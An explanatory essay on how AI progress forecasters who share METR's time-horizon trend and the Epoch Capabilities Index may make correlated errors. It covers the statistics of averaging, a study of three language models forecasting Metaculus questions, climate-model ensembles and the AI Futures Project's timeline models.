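# Correlated error among AI forecasters who rely on the same trend lines

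## The trend lines and the forecasts built on them

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for a milestone such as AI systems being able to write a company's software without human engineers. Such milestones have no past frequency to count, so forecasters usually fit a curve to a quantity that has been measured for some years and extend it into the future to make a trend line. They often use the same few trend lines. The best known, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Others track the computing power that goes into AI and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models from the research organisation Epoch AI.

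Forecasters who rely on the same trend lines may make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging many forecasts helps because one person's mistakes tend to offset another's, but mistakes that everyone took from the same chart don't offset. But forecasters may use these charts because they are the best evidence there is, in which case agreement is roughly what one would expect from people doing the job properly. To judge between these two readings of the agreement, one has to know what the lines measure and how forecasters get a date from them.

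### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) derives such a number from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers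 estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Then the AI systems attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and for each system the researchers fitted a logistic curve to that decline:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task and p is the probability that the system completes it. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the curve crosses 80% at a task length of h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 20 to 30 minutes.

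The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. A system that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

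Each system is one point on a chart, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its horizon on the vertical axis. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal steps up multiply the horizon by equal factors. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### Seven months, four months, 89 days

In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The 50% horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. o3 was already well above the fitted line, and Kwa and colleagues noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024.

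That seven-month figure is now mostly of historical interest. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and with 31 tasks of eight hours or more where there had been 14. The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, new tasks (95% interval) |
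|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fit from 2023 on the new tasks gives a doubling time of a little over four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, also gave four months in November 2026. METR re-measured just 14 models, and the 89-day figure uses only those released since 2024. METR printed no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

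Part of the speed-up between the two columns came from the new tasks. On them, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one made the trend line steeper, though hardly any new models had been added. METR thought the new tasks were better overall and accepted the change. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and in May it warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. In November it added far longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The slope has still been more stable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times,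 and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Compute, the computing power that developers spend on training AI systems and on experiments, is an input to AI, whereas the time horizon is an output. It is counted in operations (FLOP) or in dollars. Forecasters like it because the series is long and because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, which makes near-term growth partly predictable. Its growth has been uneven. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in which the compute used in training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models, the most capable of their time, grew four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. Kwa and colleagues also name compute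 scaling as something that could slow their time-horizon trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, but an index built from many overlapping ones can put old and new models on the same scale. Its points have no natural unit, so the useful figure is how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

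Forecasters can convert one series into the other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's fit from 2023, but only weakly confirms it, because the rule comes from METR's own measurements.

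Anthropic keeps an internal version too, the AECI. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company in the autumn of 2026, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's account of the assessment, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

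### From a trend to a date

A forecaster needs a starting value, a threshold and a doubling time to turn a trend line into a date. The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the starting value. The forecaster multiplies that number by the doubling time and adds the result to the starting date.

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, 167 hours, as their threshold, partly because new employees begin to contribute economic value after about that long. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching the threshold from there requires an increase by a factor of about 31, or almost exactly five doublings. With a doubling time of 196 days, five doublings take 980 days, so the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2028. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would do so in September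 2027, and with 89 days, in February 2027.

A forecast can misjudge where the trend stands now (a level error) or how fast it grows (a slope error). If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was half the estimate, one more doubling is needed and the date slips by one doubling time, whatever the threshold. A slope error accumulates with every doubling, so the date is further off for more distant thresholds. The original paper's central date for the one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounted for noise in the data but not for a possible change in the trend itself, which Kwa and colleagues thought was a larger source of uncertainty.

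Working forecasters do much the same calculation and then adjust the result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. She started from the chart, where the best model then had a horizon of about five hours and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, she used her judgment to raise her median to 24 hours and set a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March she thought this forecast was too conservative.

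In some models, the doubling time shrinks with each doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. An infinite horizon is coherent, since a system that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have no longest task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes a detailed model of AI timelines, forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors observed, in a METR note on the measure's limits, that the parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can by itself move that date between 2028 and 2050. He added that there is little data for setting this parameter.

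### Who makes the forecasts

The AI Futures Project is probably the most influential of the groups that publish dates, because of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the scenario's lead author. Epoch AI publishes its index and collects data on compute and benchmarks. For time horizons, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's estimates unchanged. METR's staff also make forecasts, as Cotra does. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. The AI companies publish projections too, and some now release their own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March 2026 its agents, working alone, finished 23% of research tasks that take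 a person two to four hours, and that in October they finished 46%. Many independent writers also make forecasts. One of them, in the essay *METR Time Horizons*, thought the January figures suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, but expected the pace to slow.

An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their mean or median. If five people forecast a milestone for 2027, 2028, 2029, 2032 and 2050, the median is 2029, but the 2050 answer raises the mean to early 2033. This is a good reason to prefer medians for dates, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its panels. Metaculus also uses a median, with more weight on recent entries. Probabilities for a yes-or-no question can be combined in the same way.

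None of these formulas accounts for where the five answers came from. The dates of February 2027, September 2027 and mid-2028 for the one-month horizon all start from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though they span almost a year and a half and would look like three separate views if three people had published them. If that estimate is twice the true value, all three dates are too early, and so is their median.

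Real forecasters may also be relying on the same trend lines. Naam, who thinks the well-known charts badly overstate what AI does in real work, says they often rest on the same METR concept and the same data. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano both issued new predictions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the updates but asked those making them, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" That sensitivity may have been justified if the graph was good evidence. But if both forecasts were based on the same graph, they may not be independent opinions.

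## What correlated error does to an average

Two forecasts made from the same graph are usually more informative than one, but less informative than two independent forecasts. The second forecast adds less when the forecasters' errors are more strongly correlated.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n forecasters each give a date for the same milestone. A forecaster's error is the forecast date minus the date the milestone is reached. Assume for now that forecasts are as likely to be early as late, and that each forecaster's error has the same variance s², so s is the typical size of a miss. Assume also that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. At r = 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and at r = 1, all forecasters are wrong by the same amount.

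The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Here there are n variances of s² and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

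The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as more forecasters join, but the term r does not change. Each error can be split into a common part, which is the same for everyone, and a private part. If the common part has variance r·s² and the private parts have variance (1 − r)·s², the errors have exactly the correlation r. Averaging makes the private parts partly cancel but leaves the common part unchanged. Any mistake in METR's 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 belongs to the common part of the error in every date forecast from it.

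If a single forecaster typically misses by three years, the average of ten independent forecasters typically misses by a little under one year. If the forecasters' errors are correlated at r = 0.2, the average misses by 1.6 years. At r = 0.8 it misses by 2.7 years, only slightly better than a single forecaster.

The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise. Independent forecasters, m of them, would have an average with variance s²/m, and setting this equal to the formula above gives

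effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

An average of any number of forecasters is equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones, so at r = 0.5 it can do no better than an average of two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with r as the average over all pairs, as long as the forecasters are equally accurate.

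A panel of weaker forecasters can therefore beat a panel of stronger ones. If ten experts typically miss by two years and their errors are correlated at 0.8, their average typically misses by 1.8 years. If ten less skilled people typically miss by three years but their errors are correlated at only 0.1, their average typically misses by 1.3 years. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) credits the general point to a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth, which showed that the quality of an average depends on both the judges' expertise and their independence.

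### Shared bias and the diversity of forecasts

The calculations so far assume that forecasters don't lean early or late overall. If they instead tend to be too early by b years across questions, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. Adding forecasters does not reduce the b² term. With a bias of two years and independent errors around it that are typically three years, the average of ten forecasters is typically off by 2.2 years, and the average of a thousand is off by 2.0.

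The correlation r doesn't measure this bias, because computing it begins by subtracting each forecaster's average error. A panel can have r = 0 and still be two years early every time, in which case the effective number makes the panel look much more accurate than it is. Distinguishing a steady bias from a common error that varies between questions takes many resolved questions. A single milestone, such as the automated coder, will have only one outcome, so the two would look the same.

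For any single question with a known answer there is also an exact relation, Page's diversity prediction theorem, named after the social scientist Scott Page:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2031 and three different panels had forecast it:

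| Forecasts | Mean | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 2029, 2034 | 2030 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| 2028, 2029, 2030 | 2029 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2027, 2029, 2040 | 2032 | 33.67 | 32.67 | 1 |

The panel in the middle row has the best individual forecasters but the worst average, because all three forecasts were too early and their errors didn't offset each other. Seeking more diversity doesn't necessarily improve the average. In the bottom row, moving one forecast from 2034 to 2040 almost quadruples the diversity, but it raises the average individual error by the same amount, so the mean is still off by a year. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) object to the popular reading of the theorem because diversity and individual error can't vary separately.

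They also checked how much averaging helps professionals, using 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of economists. A typical contest had about 35 participants. The crowd's average missed by about 20%, and a forecaster picked at random would have missed by about 22%. Mannes and colleagues found a larger gain in the same survey, with the mean forecast beating the average economist by 21%. They used six indicators and scaled the errors in each period to the panel's average error. In 40 sets of laboratory data, where people estimated quantities such as prices and distances, the mean estimate beat the average participant by 37%.

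Those gains are useful, but far smaller than independence would produce. Averaging 35 independent, unbiased forecasters should cut the typical error by 83%. By the variance formula, a gain of 21% implies an r of roughly 0.6 for the economists, and 37% implies roughly 0.4 for the laboratory participants. This calculation is crude and counts shared bias as correlation. The laboratory participants answered privately, so copying can't explain their 0.4 correlation.

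### Surprise, shared evidence and imitation

Errors can be correlated because nobody could have foreseen the outcome. For example, two people might answer every yes-or-no question with 50%. If an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, both people have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 1, even if they have never had any contact.

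Informed forecasters can have highly correlated errors too, even when their evidence is independent. Suppose two analysts each have one private clue that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the clues are independent. The event happens 90% of the time if both clues are good, 50% if they are mixed and 10% if both are bad. An analyst who sees only one clue should say 70% if it is good and 30% if it is bad. If both do this, the correlation between their errors is 0.81, although they share no evidence and never talk. The effective number of analysts is 1.1.

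The figure of 1.1 is correct for the plain average, which lowers the average squared error only from 0.21 for one analyst to 0.19. But the two forecasts together contain more information than the plain average uses. When both analysts say 70%, someone who knew that their clues were separate should say 90%, and always combining the forecasts in this way would lower the squared error to 0.17. So a high error correlation doesn't by itself show that forecasters share their evidence.

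The correlation between the forecasts themselves is more informative here. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the covariance of forecasts measures how much the forecasters' information overlaps if they are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The two analysts' forecasts have a covariance of zero, which correctly indicates that their information doesn't overlap.

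For AI timelines, a surprise might be a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips. Almost every forecast that hadn't allowed for it would be too early, even if the forecasters had worked independently.

Shared evidence and shared models are another source of correlated error. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model the correlation between two judges as depending on the cues available to them and on how they use those cues, such as the weights they give them and how consistently they apply them. They found the correlation among the cues to be central. If METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index rise and fall together, forecasts based on them will too, so two forecasters are not independent just because each uses a different one.

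Errors can also become correlated through imitation, when people move towards what others have said. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports an experiment that collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people, some of whom could see the crowd's answer so far before giving their own. In some cases this led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. The extreme case is an information cascade, in which each person follows those who came before, so a thousand forecasts contain only the evidence of the first few.

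The variance formula holds whether r comes from surprise, shared evidence or imitation. Its main limitation as a diagnosis is that it doesn't distinguish between them. Forecasters aren't at fault for correlation from surprise, because no better forecast was available. Correlation from shared evidence may be a consequence of using good evidence. With imitation, forecasters had evidence of their own and left it out. An r of 0.8 reduces the benefit of averaging equally in all three cases, but only imitation gives a clear reason to think the forecasters did something wrong.

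### Three language models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly measures error correlation among AI forecasters. Spiro gave three language models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is close to the frontier now. For each question, the models received the title and background, and each returned a probability.

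The pairwise error correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, so Spiro also recalculated the mean without the 154 questions that all three got right with extreme confidence, and it was 0.78. He concludes that the models amount to a single source with some noise, and puts their effective number at about 1.3. The formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

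Spiro measures error as the probability minus the outcome and doesn't correct for surprising outcomes. The two analysts with separate clues had an error correlation of 0.81, so a correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show that the models reason alike.

His other numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the models' shared error was due to surprise. On the same questions, the human forecasts on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If the human crowd took into account everything the models knew, the part of the error that nobody could have foreseen is at most 0.084. The covariance between two models' errors works out at about 0.125 on average. On these assumptions, surprise accounts for at most two thirds of the models' shared error, and the remaining third was foreseeable. Some of that third may only reflect news that the human forecasters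 had and the models didn't.

All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. For the reason given earlier, this shared bias doesn't affect r. Although 0.77 overstates how much reasoning the models share, the effective number of 1.2 therefore leaves out this bias.

The 0.77 correlation looks alarming when compared with the figure for people. Spiro puts the usual error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, citing *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. He didn't measure the correlation between people on his own questions. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a summary from Duke University's business school, describes the 2014 paper as being about whether to average only the judges with the best records, not about error correlation. The main comparison in the three researchers'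 2012 manuscript uses absolute errors and gives no pairwise correlations. Working backwards from its results, as above, gave correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

Direct measurements also point to higher values than 0.1 to 0.3. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) studied 28 panels of experts who had estimated quantities with known true values. They recorded only whether each estimate was above or below the truth and correlated those results. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a joint European and American nuclear safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents. If errors are roughly normal and centred on the truth, a correlation of 0.55 between above-or-below scores corresponds to about 0.76 between the errors, which would match the correlation among Spiro's three models.

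Kallen and Cooke chose that panel as one of their two illustrations partly because its experts were so dependent. Across all the panels, they could reject independence in only about half, which they thought might be less dependence than many people would expect. Human panels evidently vary a great deal, and showing that language models are three to five times as correlated as people would require people's errors on the same 568 questions.

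Spiro also looked for signs that the models were influencing human forecasters. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus forecasts from shortly before the launch with those from a few months later. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and once he allowed for that, no clear influence of the models remained. The estimated effect was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). A test of this size had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way.

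Spiro's last comparison suggests that people may have influenced the models. Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT leaned too far towards yes on much the same topics as the models, and on technology questions both overestimated by 25 percentage points. His explanation is that the models learned these biases from what people had written, which would make this a case of shared evidence. The comparison covers only five topics, with 16 technology questions, so it is at most suggestive.

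### Twenty-four climate models

Climate science has a better measurement of correlated error, because researchers can check its models against decades of observations from thousands of places. Many research centres build their own models, and official projections long relied on simple averages across them.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models there were among 24. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, air temperature and wind, by comparing its simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations. The error maps resembled one another, with an average correlation between two models of about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

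Pennell and Reichler then removed the error pattern common to all the models to measure the remaining similarity. The 24 models were still equivalent to only 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. With the common pattern kept in, one of the methods gave between three and four. Their methods differ from the formula for the effective number, but entering correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 into that formula gives roughly similar results, 4.3 and 1.6.

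Most of the overlap was between models from different institutions that had worked separately on similar principles. Dropping one model from each of six pairs built at the same centre raised the effective number by less than 10%. If AI forecasting is similar, the number of organisations that publish forecasts is a poor guide to the number of independent views.

Ignoring the overlap makes an average look more precise than it is. A post on a climate researchers' blog, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), works out what would follow if climate models were independent draws scattered around the truth. Their values for climate sensitivity, the warming that results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, would then place it between 2.7 and 3.4°C with 90% confidence, a result the post calls absurd. A tight average of AI timelines can lead to the same mistake, though AI forecasters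 mostly have to wait to see their common error, whereas climate scientists could measure theirs.

### How an average weighs shared evidence

Averaging can also lose information even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose five forecasters would put a milestone in 2034 if they had no particular evidence. All five have seen a published trend line that justifies moving the date four years earlier. Each also has a private clue, unrelated to the others' clues, that justifies moving it one more year. Each forecasts 2029, so their average is 2029. But someone who had the trend line and all five clues would move the date nine years earlier, to 2025.

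The average gives the trend line its full weight of four years but each private clue only a fifth of a year, because four of the five forecasters didn't know about that clue. Satopää (2017) gives a simpler example in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. One doctor looks only at a patient's scan and another only at a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Together their findings justify a figure above 90%, but any mean or median of the two forecasts is still 90%.

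Satopää thinks this shortfall arises because an average gives private information too little weight, whereas some earlier writers said it counts shared information too many times. In his account, a plain mean weights shared information correctly if forecasters read their evidence accurately. He shows that almost every kind of average underweights private information when forecasters know different things. Corrections typically push the average further from the starting expectation. Evidence from practice partly supports him. Satopää and colleagues built a method of combining forecasts that treats disagreement as a sign of different information, where conventional averages treat it as noise. It outperformed the conventional methods on forecasts of political events and on students' guesses of people's weights from photographs.

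Averaging suits forecasters who share a trend line better than the variance formula alone implies. Satopää notes that a mean can work well when people rely on very similar information, because there is little private information for it to lose. If the trend line is almost all there is to know, an average of fifty forecasts made from it is a good forecast, though no better than one careful reading of the chart.

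But his result depends on the forecasters reading their evidence accurately. If all fifty expect the line to continue for longer than it will, averaging does not remove the error they share. And if one of them has a good private reason to expect a slowdown, that forecast gets only one-fiftieth of the weight.

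## Which forecasts depend on which trends

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) calls METR's chart "maybe the most-watched graph in AI", but says he would choose the Epoch Capabilities Index if he could look at only one number. Many forecasters use one or both of these series, but in different ways, and how they use them determines which mistakes they share.

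A forecaster can use a trend as an input to a model by extending the line to some threshold. Any error in the line's level or slope carries over to the forecast date.

A forecast can also depend on a trend when it converts one measure into another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd converts a score on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, into a time horizon for a model that METR hadn't yet scored. The resulting estimate depends on METR's earlier measurements, although it looks new.

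Finally, people sometimes forecast the trend itself, as when Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure in 2026. These forecasts are scored against METR's test results, so a change in the tests shifts every forecaster's error at once.

| Forecaster | Shared series | How the series enters | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | METR's 80% horizon | Input | Projected compute and staff, revenue, views of company researchers |
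| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, ECI, Anthropic's AECI | Input and conversion | Employee surveys, revenue |
| Todd | METR's horizon, AECI | Conversion | Revenue, productivity surveys, compute prices |
| Cotra | METR's 50% horizon | Input and quantity forecast | Her judgment of recent growth |
| Superforecasters, on the end of 2026 | METR's 80% horizon | Quantity forecast | Unclear |
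| Wiblin | ECI, METR's 50% horizon | Input to his judgment | Revenue, trials of AI in real businesses |
| Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute | METR's horizon | Input | Their own internal data and tests |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | None from METR | None | Personal judgment |

The dependence is clearest for Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Both said in 2026 that the horizon now doubles about every four months. The Institute's figure of 4.2 months is for METR's own 80% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* relies just as directly on METR's horizon, its main metric. It extends the four-month doubling time "irresponsibly", in its own words, and arrives at AI that can do a month of software work by the end of 2027.

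### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project uses the chart in a more complicated way. Its first model, released with *AI 2027* in April 2025, used two methods, which *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes. One method extended METR's trend to the horizon of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The other started from a forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for the gap between such tests and real work.

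In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal argued at length that this model gave too much weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's data well, and that the model didn't reproduce the past when run backwards.

Forecasters who make the disputed assumption that growth is superexponential are barely affected by errors in METR's estimate of the current horizon, but very exposed to errors in its doubling time. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends on the first doubling time but not on the starting horizon. METR could have overestimated today's horizon a hundredfold without changing that date. But if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, an error of one month in the first doubling time moves the date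 by ten months.

The AI Futures Project's team rejected most of the criticisms but conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500. The model's poor fit to past data was largely due to a bug. The team then fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus a few smaller ones. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nearly all of this shift came from changes to the model rather than new measurements. Anyone who had taken their dates from the original model would therefore have shared its error even if METR's chart had been perfect.

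The team moved further away from titotal on superexponential growth, deciding that the 45% weight they had given it was too low. They argue mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve can reach in finite time only by growing faster than exponentially. They also think that very long tasks draw on the same general skills, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

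One reader of Todd's post doubts this, because a junior programmer who can finish several-week tasks with little supervision isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years. The argument from infinity shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible, not that it will do so in the next few doublings. Forecasts of dates in the late 2020s depend on the bend coming that soon.

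### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. The new model still relies on METR's trend up to the automated coder milestone. Each forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need. The model calculates how much effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, would produce that horizon. It then simulates how soon a leading AI company will have that much compute, using projections of the company's chips and staff and of how much its own AI speeds up research. Many runs with different settings give a spread of dates.

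The forecast does not use the horizon directly after the automated coder. The next stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research and matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. The length of this stage depends partly on how fast AI improves at that skill. But the stage starts at the forecast date of the automated coder, so an error in METR's trend still carries over.

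With Lifland's settings, the new model put full automation of coding up to five years later than the old one. About one of those years came from new estimates, mostly of how the horizon grows. Two came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute that experiments use. So METR's trend accounted for at most a fifth of the change.

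The trend mattered more to how confident anyone could be. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much, though he knew of no better single source. The model gave three dates for an automated coder from the same chart: 2029 with his settings, which assume superexponential growth; 2034 with plain exponential growth instead; and 2030 with exponential growth at the recent doubling time of about four months.

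By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had come to expect faster progress, largely because of METR's trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they called it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three of their four main reasons concerned METR's series: they had switched to its new version, added three newly tested models, and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). The fourth was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

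Lifland thought it would need a horizon of 125 years. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, he calculated how much each of his disagreements with Kokotajlo changed the forecast date. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with his own moved the date from June to October 2028. Also replacing the required horizon moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date Lifland's full settings gave.

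Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would add 31 months, but in the model they add only 14 because the doublings speed up. So a very large disagreement about what an automated coder requires changes the date fairly little. If the speed-up doesn't happen, both forecasts are too early, and Lifland's has to move later by more because it requires more doublings.

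### Coding uplift and revenue

Kokotajlo had written in December that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, if there were data. The project began doing so in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept the horizon method but added one based on uplift, which got the most weight, and one based on revenue. The reasons it gave for adding them were that it's unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth.

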